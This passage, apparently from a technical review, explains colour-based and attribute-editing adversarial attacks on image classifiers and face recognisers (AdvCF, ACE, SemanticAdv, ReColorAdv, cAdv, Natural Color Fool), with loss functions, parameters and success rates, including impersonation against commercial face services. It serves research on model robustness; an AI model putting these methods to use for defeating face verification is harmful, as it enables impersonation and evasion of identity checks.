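Each parameter starts at its lower limit, so it cannot fall below its starting value. A piece of the curve becomes flatter only when other parameters grow, which increases S.

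The same procedure works on other kinds of model if the attacker changes the loss. Zhao and colleagues tried it on segmentation models, using 1,449 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection. In white-box attacks on four models, the score for overlap between predicted and true regions fell to between 28% and 45% of its original value. The images also transferred to models other than the surrogate, but less strongly, with the score falling to between 44% and 77% of its original value.

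### What does a limit on the curve allow?

The slope of each piece is proportional to its parameter, so the limits in step 4 keep the steepest piece of a curve at most ε times as steep as the flattest. If ε is 1, all the pieces have the same slope and the curve is a straight line.

This also determines how much a pixel's intensity can change. To raise one intensity as much as possible, an attacker gives every piece below it the largest parameter and every piece above it the smallest. The largest possible rise is from 1/(√ε + 1) to √ε/(√ε + 1). With ε at 16, that is from 0.2 to 0.8, or from 51 to 204 on the 0–255 scale. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space*, an earlier preprint of the AdvCF paper, reported smaller but still large changes, with a maximum of about 90 in a typical picture.

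Zhao and colleagues call the set of permitted curves an explicit attack space because K and ε fully define it before the attack starts. They contrast it with ReColorAdv and cAdv, two other gradient-based colour attacks that control their recolourings less directly.

Because AdvCF's search space is explicit, we can check how well the search works. Every curve permitted at ε = 8 is also permitted at ε = 16, and any curve with 8 pieces can be redrawn with 64, so a good search should never do worse when either number is raised. AdvCF met this expectation on Inception-V3, where its success rate rose from 80.0% with K = 32 and ε = 8 to 88.7% with K = 64 and ε = 16. Transfer to ResNet-50 rose from 26.6% to 37.0%. More pieces take longer to optimise. Reducing K from 64 to 8 shortened the running time by a quarter but lowered the success rate by 15%.

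The value of ε limits how far the curve bends, but this is only a rough guide to how odd the picture looks. The same curve might give a street scene a pleasant warm tone and turn a face orange. Zhao and colleagues saw the colour changes grow stronger as they raised ε, and chose 64 and 16 as a compromise.

### Why random curves do badly

To test how much the gradients help, Zhao and colleagues also drew the parameters at random from the permitted range. This variant did much worse than AdvCF, even with ten times as many attempts. It also got worse as K increased, whereas AdvCF improved. They explain that the number of possible curves grows exponentially with K, so random draws are less likely to find one that works.

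Another, simpler reason is probably that when an attacker draws 64 slopes independently, the steep and flat pieces largely cancel out, so the curve stays close to the diagonal. For ε = 16, a rough calculation suggests that a random curve with 64 pieces typically moves a middle grey by only about 8 levels out of 255, compared with about 23 for a curve with 8 pieces. Most random curves with many pieces would therefore hardly change the picture.

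If so, the experiment exaggerates the benefit of gradients. ColorFool also searches at random, but each draw shifts a whole region in one direction, so the shifts don't cancel out. A fairer test would draw smooth random curves that bend as far as the ones AdvCF finds.

### How ACE differs

Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE), the conference version from 2020, uses the same kind of curve. Its parameters must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and Zhao and colleagues discourage strong bending with a penalty instead of forbidding it. The attack minimises:

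L(F(x)) + λ · Σ(θᵢ − 1/K)²

The first term is the Carlini-Wagner loss for the recoloured picture. The second term grows as the parameters move away from their starting values, and λ sets its weight. Zhao and colleagues used λ = 5 and K = 64, with up to 500 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser.

With a penalty, each picture gets its own compromise between fooling the classifier and staying close to the original, so nobody can say in advance how far the curve will bend. An ACE parameter can also fall to 0, which makes a piece of the curve flat and merges all the shades in it into one. AdvCF's lower limit on the parameters prevents this.

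The table compares ACE with the first version of the attack that had hard limits. Zhao and colleagues generated all the images by attacking Inception-V3. They calculated transfer rates only on images that Inception-V3 and the other classifier had labelled the same before the attack.

| Version | Largest change, out of 255 | Inception-V3 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
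| Penalty, λ = 5 (ACE) | 46 | 93.2% | 41.1% | 16.4% | 14.9% | 12.4% |
| Hard limits, ε = 16 | 90 | 88.7% | 57.8% | 37.0% | 30.2% | 29.0% |

The version with hard limits did slightly worse on Inception-V3 and much better on the other four classifiers. Larger colour changes probably explain most of the improvement. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) also tested the penalty version without its penalty in an early preprint, *A Differentiable Color Filter for Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Images*. Removing the penalty barely changed success on Inception-V3 (from 93.2% to 93.9%) but raised transfer to ResNet-152 from 20.4% to 31.7%. It also raised the largest colour change from 46 to 90, the same as in the later version with ε = 16. Zhao and colleagues had described the images made without a penalty as excessively coloured, but AdvCF's standard setting allows colour changes about as large.

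AdvCF and ACE have each been used as names for both versions. The penalty version was called AdvCF in the February 2020 preprint and ACE in the conference paper later that year. Zhao and colleagues introduced the hard limits in November 2020 under the name ACE, then switched back to AdvCF in the 2022 revision. When a paper lists either name as a baseline, λ indicates the penalty version, and ε as a limit on the parameters indicates the version with hard limits. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, for example, gives the formula with the penalty, so "ACE" there means the conference version.

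The ACE paper also tries separate curves for separate regions. A picture of cats on a blanket looked more natural when the blanket's colours were allowed to change more than the cats' colours, because blankets come in many colours. The attack would then depend on a segmentation model, as ColorFool does. Zhao and colleagues show example pictures but don't report success rates for this variant.

### A comparison at similar transfer rates

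In the final paper, published in 2023, Zhao and colleagues matched the attacks' transfer rates to fairly compare their running times, resistance to defences and how acceptable people found the images. They adjusted the limits of four other gradient attacks to match AdvCF's rates. They list no such adjustment for ColorFool, which had 500 trials per picture, while the gradient attacks had 100 steps.

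All the attacks were run on the same 1,000 photographs from an ImageNet-style collection made for a 2017 competition, with Inception-V3 as the surrogate model. DDN, in the table, is an attack that adds noise with a small L2 norm.

| Attack | Seconds per picture | Inception-V3 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient attack | 10 | 100.0% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 36.7% | 33.2% |
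| DDN | 10 | 100.0% | 25.9% | 34.8% | 36.4% | 34.6% |
| cAdv | 15 | 93.0% | 58.6% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 34.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 15 | 90.0% | 56.5% | 36.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| ColorFool | 40 | 60.2% | 69.6% | 41.6% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| AdvCF | 12 | 88.7% | 62.1% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 30.3% |

AdvCF was more than three times as fast as ColorFool, and processing pictures in batches of 25 cut its time to about one second per picture. On Inception-V3, its success rate was 28.5 percentage points higher than ColorFool's but the lowest of the five gradient attacks. For about one picture in nine, the search found no permitted curve that changed the label.

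The transfer rates can't be used to rank the attacks, since Zhao and colleagues deliberately made them similar. Averaged over the four classifiers, ColorFool's rate was 41.9% and AdvCF's was 39.5%. ColorFool did better on AlexNet and ResNet-50. AdvCF led on the other two by 2.5 points or less, which could easily be chance with 1,000 pictures. In the November 2020 preprint, Zhao and colleagues claimed that AdvCF beat ColorFool by 30 points in transfer on photographs of scenes. That claim is not in the final paper, and the ImageNet results show no such lead.

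The gap between 88.7% and 60.2% on Inception-V3 reflects both how the attacks recolour a picture and what they know about the classifier, since only AdvCF uses its gradients. Zhao and colleagues called this comparison unfair to ColorFool in the 2022 revision, but they removed the remark from the final paper and kept the figures.

More trials wouldn't have closed the gap, since Zhao and colleagues reported in the conference paper that ColorFool reached 64.6% on the same collection and classifier with 1,000 trials and 65.4% with 1,500. AdvCF also did worse on Inception-V3 than on the other four classifiers, where direct attacks succeeded on 94.9% to 99.5% of pictures. Images made to fool those four fooled Inception-V3 only 15.5% to 17.2% of the time.

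AdvCF did better on photographs of places. On 600 pictures from the 2018 image-privacy challenge, its white-box success rate was at least 98% against all four classifiers, and its transfer rates ranged from 38.3% to 79.1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that scenes are easier to attack because they share more features, which makes classifiers less confident about them.

The final AdvCF paper appeared in 2023, but its five ImageNet classifiers date from between 2012 and 2017, and the 88.7% figure was already in the 2020 preprint. All five are convolutional networks, so the table doesn't show how well AdvCF would work against newer designs such as vision transformers.

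### Aiming for an Instagram style

Someone who recolours a photograph before posting it may be happy with a visible change if it looks like a deliberate style. Zhao and colleagues made a version of AdvCF for this purpose. They first apply a popular Instagram filter to the original, which gives a target picture, xₑₙₕ. The attack then starts again from the original and minimises:

L(F(x)) + λ · ‖F(x) − xₑₙₕ‖₂²

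The first term is again the Carlini-Wagner loss. The second pulls the colours towards the filtered picture. Zhao and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 0.0001 without tuning it. If each intensity in a 299-by-299 photograph differs from the filtered picture by 0.1, the weighted second term is only about 0.27, while the original label's score may exceed its rival's by several points. The search should therefore focus on fooling the classifier first. Once the first term reaches its minimum, the search can improve only the style.

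The Instagram filters Nashville and Toaster alone lowered the classifier's accuracy from 95.1% on the original images to 86.2% and 87.8%, respectively. Attacks guided by those filters lowered it to 8.7% and 8.5%, so nearly all of the loss came from the attack rather than the Instagram style.

Guiding the style made the images less likely to fool other models. In the November 2020 preprint, images made against Inception-V3 fooled ResNet-50 about 21% of the time with either filter, compared with 37.0% for the ordinary version. This is a serious drawback for privacy, because someone posting a photograph usually doesn't know which classifier will process it.

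Zhao and colleagues also used the style-guided version against NIMA, a model that predicts how highly people will rate a photograph. They imagined a photographer who wants to stop a website from automatically selecting and promoting a stolen picture. They tried to lower the predicted ratings of 1,000 high-quality photographs to 5 out of 10 or below without making the photographs less attractive. The attack succeeded on 25.6% of them with the Nashville style and 39.3% with Toaster, while the filters alone lowered the ratings that far on fewer than 2%. The two noise attacks succeeded on all of them. Zhao and colleagues infer that NIMA's assessment of overall colour is hard to manipulate with a colour curve, but that the model also relies on fine pixel patterns that noise easily disrupts.

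## How does the attribute-editing SemanticAdv fool face recognition?

The attribute-editing SemanticAdv of Qiu and colleagues uses a face recogniser's gradients to adjust the internal values of an image generator. AdvCF similarly uses a classifier's gradients, but it adjusts a colour curve.

SemanticAdv mainly targets face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system accepts the pair if the distance between the embeddings is below a threshold. The operator sets the threshold by choosing a false-positive rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts. For one network in the experiments, a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a threshold of 1.244, and 1 in 10,000 gives 0.597. The attack is targeted, because the attacker has to bring the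 embedding of one person's photograph within that distance of a chosen other person's. This gets harder as the threshold shrinks.

### Mixing two versions of a face

The generator is StarGAN, a model that edits attributes in portraits. It takes a portrait x and a list c of ones and zeros that records whether the face has blond hair, eyeglasses and so on. If the attacker flips one entry to get a new list c′, StarGAN redraws the face with that attribute added or removed and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. An encoder E turns the portrait and the list into a feature map, a grid with many numbers at each position describing that part of the picture. A decoder D then draws a picture from the feature map.

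The attack runs the encoder once with the original list and once with the new one, then mixes the two feature maps:

f* = β ⊙ E(x, c) + (1 − β) ⊙ E(x, c′)

x* = D(f*)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and β holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for each entry in the map. If an entry is 2 in the original map and 5 in the edited one, a weight of 0.25 gives 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.25. Setting all the weights to 1 reproduces the original face, and setting them all to 0 gives the ordinary StarGAN edit.

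StarGAN doesn't reproduce a photograph perfectly even when the attributes stay the same. To reduce this error, Qiu and colleagues first look for a slightly different input whose reconstruction is as close as possible to the real photograph, then build the feature map from that input.

The attack then adjusts β to minimise:

max{κ, Φ(x*, x_target)} + λ · S(β)

Φ is the distance between the embeddings of the mixed picture and the target person's photograph, and κ is the threshold. The first term shrinks as the two faces become more alike to the recogniser and stops shrinking once the distance reaches κ. The second term keeps the mixture smooth:

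S(β) = Σ‖β(h+1, w) − β(h, w)‖² + Σ‖β(h, w+1) − β(h, w)‖²

The smoothness term sums the squared differences between the weight at each position (row h, column w) and the weights directly below and to the right. Neighbouring positions therefore tend to get similar weights, which discourages speckle. λ sets how much smoothness counts.

### Why mixing the attributes themselves fails

Qiu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,280 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with attribute labels. They paired each person with a target and made 17 adversarial images per pair, one for each of 17 attributes that don't determine identity, mostly expressions and hair colours. The recognisers were ResNets with 50 or 101 layers, trained with either softmax loss or cosine loss.

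The SemanticAdv paper also reports a simpler attack that mixes the two attribute lists with a single weight α, giving StarGAN αc + (1 − α)c′ as input. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, this attack fooled the 101-layer softmax network for 0.08% of the pairs (one pair in 1,280). Mixing feature maps succeeded for 99.38% to 100%, depending on which StarGAN layer was used. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, mixing feature maps still succeeded for 99.45% of the pairs with the best layer and 59.53% with the worst, while mixing attributes never succeeded.

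Qiu and colleagues explain the difference by how many weights the attacker can adjust. With one weight, the attacker can only choose among intermediates between a face with black hair and the same face with blond hair, and none of these is likely to resemble the target. β has many more weights. In a version of the attack for street scenes, it has 16 × 16 × 1,024 = 262,144, more than the 196,608 colour values in the picture.

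SemanticAdv's other results suggest that mixing attributes with a single weight didn't help at all. It fooled each of the four recognisers at exactly the same rate as ordinary StarGAN edits with no search, which was between 0.08% and 0.31% of the pairs. Changing someone's hair colour with StarGAN therefore almost never makes them pass for the target. The attack works because of the fine-grained mixing, and the attribute only determines what can be mixed.

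Qiu and colleagues tested whether the attack is just ordinary noise on top of a hair-colour change. For comparison, they edited faces with StarGAN and then added noise with the 2017 Carlini-Wagner attack. They made both sets of images against the 101-layer softmax network at the stricter threshold and tested them on the 50-layer one at the looser threshold. SemanticAdv succeeded 86.2% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the edit plus noise. Mixing feature maps evidently produces something other than an edit plus standard noise, although the test doesn't show whether a person would describe all of the change as new hair.

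### Seventeen attempts against one

The headline success rate counts a pair as a success if any of its 17 images fools the recogniser. The Carlini-Wagner attack gets one image per pair. Qiu and colleagues consider this a fair comparison because choosing among attributes is one of their method's advantages, but they also report the average over the 17 images and the share of pairs for which all 17 worked. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the results were:

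| Recogniser | Any of 17 works | Average of the 17 | All 17 work | Noise, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, softmax | 100% | 83.53% | 33.59% | 100% |
| 101 layers, softmax | 100% | 76.64% | 19.84% | 100% |
| 50 layers, cosine | 100% | 95.57% | 67.03% | 100% |
| 101 layers, cosine | 100% | 91.13% | 48.67% | 100% |

Per image, the noise attack succeeded more often than SemanticAdv on all four networks. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 the difference is small, because SemanticAdv's average success rate was at least 98.98%. An attacker who has the recogniser's parameters and cares only about success has no reason to prefer SemanticAdv to noise, so its advantage must be in transfer or in how the pictures look.

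### Which attributes were easier to exploit?

At the looser threshold, edits to almost every attribute succeeded almost every time. At the stricter one, making the skin paler or adding eyeglasses still succeeded often, but "mouth slightly open" and "arched eyebrows" succeeded less than half the time. Qiu and colleagues conclude that attributes involving colour or the whole face are easier to exploit than small local shapes, and that recognisers are more robust to changes in shape than in colour.

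The second conclusion doesn't follow as easily. Opening the mouth probably changes StarGAN's feature map much less in the rest of the face than making the whole face paler does. Where the original and edited maps agree, mixing them has no effect, whatever the weights, so local attributes may give the attacker less to change. A fairer test of the recognisers would compare edits that change the feature map by the same amount.

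### Face services that the attacker never queried

Qiu and colleagues also tried transfer attacks on three commercial services, Face++, AliYun and Microsoft's Azure, using images made against their 101-layer softmax network. Two of the baselines, MI-FGSM and M-DI²-FGSM, are noise attacks designed to transfer well, with an L∞ limit of 8. Azure provided no thresholds for particular false-positive rates, so its results use a threshold of 0.5 on the likelihood that the two faces match.

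| Image submitted | Face++, 1 in 1,000 | Face++, 1 in 10,000 | AliYun, 1 in 1,000 | AliYun, 1 in 10,000 | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 67.69% | 48.21% | 36.50% | 19.50% | 15.63% |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 56.12% | 33.67% | 30.00% | 18.00% | 12.04% |
| MI-FGSM | 53.89% | 30.57% | 29.50% | 17.50% | 10.82% |
| StarGAN edit plus Carlini-Wagner noise | 47.45% | 26.02% | 20.00% | 8.50% | 5.56% |
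| Carlini-Wagner noise alone | 37.24% | 20.41% | 18.00% | 9.50% | 3.09% |
| Original photograph | 2.04% | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

SemanticAdv came first in every column, but some of the leads are small. The AliYun figures are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests the test used about 200 pictures. If so, SemanticAdv beat the best noise attack there by 13 pictures at the looser threshold and by three at the stricter one, and a lead of three could easily be luck. The Face++ results are more convincing. It is unclear from the test's description whether each face had one edited version or the best of several.

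Much of the success came from making the images more extreme than was needed to fool the surrogate. When Qiu and colleagues stopped the search at the surrogate's 1-in-1,000 threshold, only 20.00% of the images fooled Face++ at its own 1-in-1,000 setting. Using the surrogate's 1-in-10,000 threshold raised this to 58.25%, and aiming for a still smaller distance (κ = 0.30) gave the 67.69% in the table. ColorFool's images, which barely fool the surrogate, seem to transfer poorly for the same reason. However, people found the more extreme faces less natural. The transfer rate among the four research networks never exceeded 0.5% when the surrogate and the tested network both used the 1-in-10,000 threshold.

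The noise attacks might have done as well with a looser limit, such as the 16 that Zhao and colleagues used when they matched noise to colour attacks. The table therefore supports a claim only about noise of size 8.

### Facial landmarks and street scenes

Qiu and colleagues also attacked a network that marks 68 points on a face. They tried to make it rotate the eye points by 90 degrees or place the points outside a box. Adding eyeglasses and pale skin again worked best, and arched eyebrows worked worst.

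For street scenes, SemanticAdv uses another generator, which draws a picture from a map labelling each region as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The attacker adds a car to the map near a pedestrian, then mixes the feature maps for the scenes with and without the car. In one example, the segmentation network failed to detect the pedestrian. In another, it labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian. The paper shows pictures of these attacks but gives no success rate.

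### Searching the attributes directly

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues published a related attack in the same year, in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They use gradients to search for attribute values that fool the model, without changing the feature maps directly. Their main target was a classifier that labels CelebA faces male or female, with 99.7% accuracy on ordinary test pictures. They attacked 500 pictures using two generators, Fader Networks and AttGAN. For comparison, they drew ten random attribute settings for each picture and kept the most damaging one.

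| Generator and attributes | Accuracy after the search | Accuracy after ten random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network, age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader Network, nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Network, three attributes at once | 1.0% to 3.0% | 81.0% to 89.0% |
| AttGAN, five attributes | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN, six attributes | 39.4% | 40.4% |

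Joshi and colleagues conclude that attacks get stronger as the attacker controls more attributes. In a synthetic test with 100-number inputs, they found that accuracy fell as the number of adjustable directions rose. The number of attributes isn't the only factor, though, since changing nose shape alone in a Fader Network was a far stronger attack than changing five attributes in AttGAN. With those five attributes, ten random guesses worked far better than the gradient search. Better settings clearly existed, so the search probably got stuck.

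Qiu and colleagues call this approach less flexible and less effective than their own, but their 0.08% figure doesn't measure it, because their test changed one attribute at a time and had to make a face match one particular stranger. Joshi and colleagues could change several attributes together and only had to flip a binary answer. The correct answer can also become unclear to people, because both AttGAN attacks could adjust a moustache, which may change what a viewer would say about the person's sex.

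*Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) did later run an attack of this kind on identity. Its baseline, "AttAttack", edits age with AttGAN, which matches the method of Joshi and colleagues. The target was a classifier that names one of 307 celebrities, and any wrong name counted as a success. AttAttack succeeded on 71.80% of 500 pictures, while the paper's own white-box attacks, which adjust a diffusion model (a generator that builds a picture by removing noise step by step), reached 99.2% to 100%. Their images were also closer to real ones. Their FID, which measures how far a set of pictures is from a reference set, was about 37 to 38, compared with 48.92 for AttAttack and 30.67 for unaltered photographs. Wang and colleagues cite the attack of Qiu and colleagues but don't run it, although the two papers share an author, Chaowei Xiao.

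### Why the attack doesn't carry over to ImageNet

ColorFool and AdvCF can recolour any photograph, but editing an attribute requires a generator that can reproduce that kind of picture and change one property without disturbing the others. Joshi and colleagues identify the second requirement as a key obstacle because attributes tend to be entangled. StarGAN learns to separate them by training on thousands of portraits labelled with the same list of attributes. ImageNet's labels identify only the object in each picture, and no single list of attributes would suit goldfish, street signs and sofas. Wang and colleagues likewise say AttAttack is hard to extend to other datasets because it relies on manual labels.

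Text can partly replace the labels. *SemDiff* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, to teach a diffusion model the difference between "face" and "smiling face". It optimises the weights of several such attributes together, because changing only one would require a large and obvious edit. The paper tests the attack on faces, animals and ImageNet. However, someone still has to write a suitable list of attributes for each task. The attack also starts from a picture that the model generates rather than a given photograph, so its scores can't be compared with those of attacks that recolour a fixed set of ImageNet pictures. Some of the edits also come close to changing the object itself. In one example, a classifier mistakes a dog for a cat after the attack adds small amounts of the attributes "pointed ears of cat" and "short snout of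 cat".

### What newer face attacks compare themselves with

Recent papers on fooling face recognition tend to choose newer baselines. *Adv-CPG* (2025), which generates customised portraits that fool recognisers, lists twelve unrestricted attacks for comparison, seven based on makeup and five on other changes to the face, but not the attack of Qiu and colleagues. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compare their attack, BoundStyle, with DiffPrivate, which they consider the strongest recent attack of this type. BoundStyle adjusts the internal code from which StyleGAN3 generates a face, and runs about 9.5 times as fast as DiffPrivate.

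Shapira and colleagues also found evidence that DiffPrivate adds faint noise alongside its visible edits. JPEG compression greatly reduced the attack's success. Compression mostly removes fine detail, so a real change of age or expression should survive it. Any attack that edits a face through thousands of separate weights may also rely on such noise.

Success rates from these papers can't be compared directly with the older ones. Shapira and colleagues mainly try to stop a recogniser from matching two photographs of the same person, whereas Qiu and colleagues try to make it match two different people. *Adv-TGD* (2026), an impersonation attack that edits faces with a text-guided diffusion model, reports higher success than its noise, makeup and semantic baselines. However, it does so at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100, ten times the rate in the looser setting of the Face++ test.

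How a system prepares a photograph before recognition can matter even more. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) reports that MI-FGSM, one of the noise attacks in the Face++ comparison, succeeded 40.9% of the time with one preparation method and 1.9% with another, even though the thresholds were recalibrated for each.

Many deployed systems also run checks before they compare faces. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that first test whether a live person is in front of the camera, then score the image's quality, and then match the face. A SemanticAdv image uploaded as a file may not have to pass the first check, but a printout held up to a door camera would.

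## How do ReColorAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool choose their colours?

ReColorAdv and cAdv, both from 2019, and Natural Color Fool (NCF), from 2022, are colour attacks that often appear beside ColorFool and AdvCF in comparison tables. Like AdvCF, all three are white-box attacks that follow a model's gradients. Researchers still use them. For example, *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) compares its attack with NCF and the hue-saturation attack. A photograph of a red car on a grey road under a blue sky will show how the three attacks differ.

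### ReColorAdv: one new colour for each old colour

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, start from the idea that people notice a uniform change less than separate changes to individual pixels. ReColorAdv therefore applies a single function, f, to every pixel. If f slightly lightens one shade of red, it does so wherever that shade occurs. The hue-saturation attack also does this, but with only two numbers to adjust.

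ReColorAdv stores new colours only for a grid of old ones, because storing one for every possible colour would take too much space. The stronger version uses CIELUV, a colour space similar to Lab, in which L is lightness and U and V describe the colour. The grid has 16 levels of L and 32 each of U and V, which makes 16,384 points. Each point stores three numbers, so the attack adjusts 49,152 numbers, compared with AdvCF's 192.

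Most colours in a photograph fall between grid points. ReColorAdv finds the eight points that form a cube around such a colour and averages their new colours, giving nearer points more weight. This is called trilinear interpolation. If one point becomes lighter by 4 and its neighbour by 8, a colour halfway between them becomes lighter by 6.

The attack looks for the function that minimises:

L(f) + λ · Σ‖d(g) − d(g′)‖₂

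L(f) is a form of the Carlini-Wagner loss. In the second term, d(g) = f(g) − g is the change in colour at grid point g, and the sum covers all pairs of neighbouring points g and g′. The term grows when similar colours change in different ways, so an attack that lightens green will tend to lighten yellow-green too. Laidlaw and Feizi set λ to 0.05, run 300 steps and keep the result with the lowest loss.

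ReColorAdv uses a coarser grid for lightness because, with more lightness levels, the attack sometimes recoloured light and dark shades of the same hue very differently. For example, it turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

In ReColorAdv, a pixel's new red intensity can depend on its old red, green and blue intensities, whereas in AdvCF it depends only on the old red. Laidlaw and Feizi tested the effect of this difference on CIFAR-10, using 100 steps. The full CIELUV attack cut a 32-layer ResNet's accuracy from 92.3% to 4.4%, while a version that treated the channels separately cut it to 8.4%. In RGB the difference was smaller (8.2% against 9.3%).

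### How far can ReColorAdv change a colour?

After each step, ReColorAdv clips any change that exceeds a fixed limit. In RGB, the limit is 0.1 of the scale, or about 25 out of 255. In CIELUV, it is 0.06 of the scale in each channel, which is 6 units of lightness. For U and V, the paper's scaling formula gives a limit of 12 units, but its appendix gives 3.

"Unrestricted" is therefore a loose label for ReColorAdv. The RGB version keeps every pixel value within about 25 of the original. This is an L∞ limit like the one on a noise attack, but it is larger, and pixels of the same colour must change in the same way. The CIELUV version has the same kind of limit in different coordinates. Laidlaw and Feizi call the attack "functional" and want its images to be indistinguishable from the originals, whereas most colour attacks are meant only to be non-suspicious. Later papers group it with the unrestricted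 attacks because it recolours the picture instead of adding noise. Its scores depend on the limit experimenters choose.

In the example photograph, the car has to stay red. Under the RGB limit, a red of (200, 30, 30) can shift to anything between about (175, 5, 5) and (225, 55, 55). The road may take on a slight tint, and the sky may become a little greener or duller. A stop sign in exactly the same red as the car has to change with it, because ReColorAdv doesn't distinguish between objects.

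### cAdv: steering a network that colours black-and-white photographs

cAdv throws away the original colours and asks another neural network for new ones. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, use a colourisation network that turns black-and-white photographs into colour ones. The network takes three inputs:

- the picture's lightness (L in Lab);
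- colour hints, which are a and b values for a few places in the picture;
- a mask that marks where those places are.

A person normally supplies the hints, for example by marking a jacket as green. cAdv instead adjusts the hints and the mask together, using gradients backpropagated from the classifier through the colourisation network, which stays fixed. The colourisation network learned to produce plausible colours that follow the outlines of objects, so its output changes smoothly within an object and contains no speckle.

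The example photograph has some colours that people expect and others that they don't. Roads are usually grey, but a car could be almost any colour. cAdv estimates which is which from the network's own predictions. For each pixel, the network gives a probability for each of many colours, and the entropy of those probabilities measures how spread out they are. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability falls on similar colours, and high when several different colours are plausible. The attack uses it as follows:

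1. Blur the original a and b channels slightly and sort the pixels into eight clusters of similar colour.
2. Calculate the average entropy of each cluster.
3. Choose the k clusters with the lowest entropy, pick 50 places in them, and use the original colours there as the starting hints.
4. Adjust the hints and mask until the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants and its confidence in that label stops changing much.

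Bhattad and colleagues preferred k = 4, and papers call this version cAdv₄. The clusters group colours rather than objects, so a grey road and a grey building may fall in the same cluster.

More hints generally bring the picture closer to its original colours. But with 500 hints the results often looked unrealistic, because it was hard to match so many original colours and fool the classifier at once. Varying the number of hints from 25 to 100 hardly affected success on the attacked model, with cAdv₄ reaching its chosen wrong label on ResNet-50 for 99.4% to 99.8% of pictures.

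Taking the hints from more clusters also keeps more of the original colours, but the attack generally transfers less well. Of the images made against ResNet-50, 17.4% fooled a 152-layer ResNet when the hints came from two clusters, 14.1% with four and 6.5% with all eight. A single cluster was an exception, at 12.1%.

cAdv starts from the original colours, but step 4 can change the hints. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore overstates the constraint when it says that cAdv forces the low-entropy clusters to keep their colours. cAdv makes large changes in those clusters less likely but sets no limit on them. On average, the largest change to any pixel value in a cAdv₄ image was 0.448 of the scale, or about 114 out of 255.

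In the example, the road and sky would probably get hints and stay close to grey and blue, while the car could turn green or blue. It couldn't turn bright yellow, because cAdv keeps the original lightness, which is about 43 for this red, and a vivid yellow has a lightness of about 97. The nearest result would be olive or brown. Fixed lightness also produces patches that differ from their surroundings in colour but not in brightness. Bhattad and colleagues suggest that such patches are rare in natural photographs and that cAdv may fool classifiers partly by creating them.

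The cAdv paper also tried changing the colourisation network's weights, without hints. In one image, a grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled a plainly visible car as a tench, a kind of fish. The paper suggests that the classifier may have associated the blue with water. Changing the weights made the search easier but the colours unrealistic, so the image shows what classifiers associate with a label rather than what cAdv normally produces.

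The same paper adapts cAdv to image captioning and introduces a companion attack, tAdv, which adds texture from another picture instead of changing colours.

### Natural Color Fool: colours from real photographs

Yuan and colleagues thought the earlier attacks restricted colour changes too much to transfer well. In their view, ReColorAdv's range is too small, cAdv protects too many colours, and ColorFool's protected categories depend on its designers' intuition. Natural Color Fool allows larger changes but takes its colours from real photographs.

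Its library comes from ADE20K, the labelled scenes behind ColorFool's segmentation model. For each of the 150 classes, Yuan and colleagues sorted the objects into 20 groups by colour and stored the colour distribution of one object from each group. The library therefore holds 3,000 distributions, each recording which colours an object has and in what proportions. NCF then works as follows:

1. A segmentation model finds the classes in the picture.
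2. For each class, the attack draws one of the 20 distributions at random. It mixes them in proportion to the area each class covers, which gives a target distribution for the whole picture.
3. It recolours the picture to match the target's average colour and the spread of its colours.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has 50 versions, and keeps the one that comes closest to fooling the surrogate, or fools it by the widest margin.
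5. It fine-tunes that version with 15 gradient steps. This is the neighbourhood search.
6. It runs steps 2 to 5 ten times in all and keeps the best result.

Step 3 applies one formula to every pixel x, written as its three Lab values:

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

Here μ is the picture's average colour and μ_H is the target's. T is a 3-by-3 matrix chosen so that TΣTᵀ = Σ_H, where Σ and Σ_H are the covariance matrices of the picture and the target. A covariance matrix records how much L, a and b each vary and how far they vary together. Many matrices satisfy the equation, and NCF uses the Monge-Kantorovich solution, which moves the colours as little as possible on average. The neighbourhood search may then change each of the nine entries of T by up to 0.2.

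NCF's formula treats every pixel alike, whichever segment it belongs to. The formula matches the palette of the whole picture, so the colours can land on the wrong objects. Fazlija and colleagues, however, describe NCF as colouring the segments of an image according to realistic distributions.

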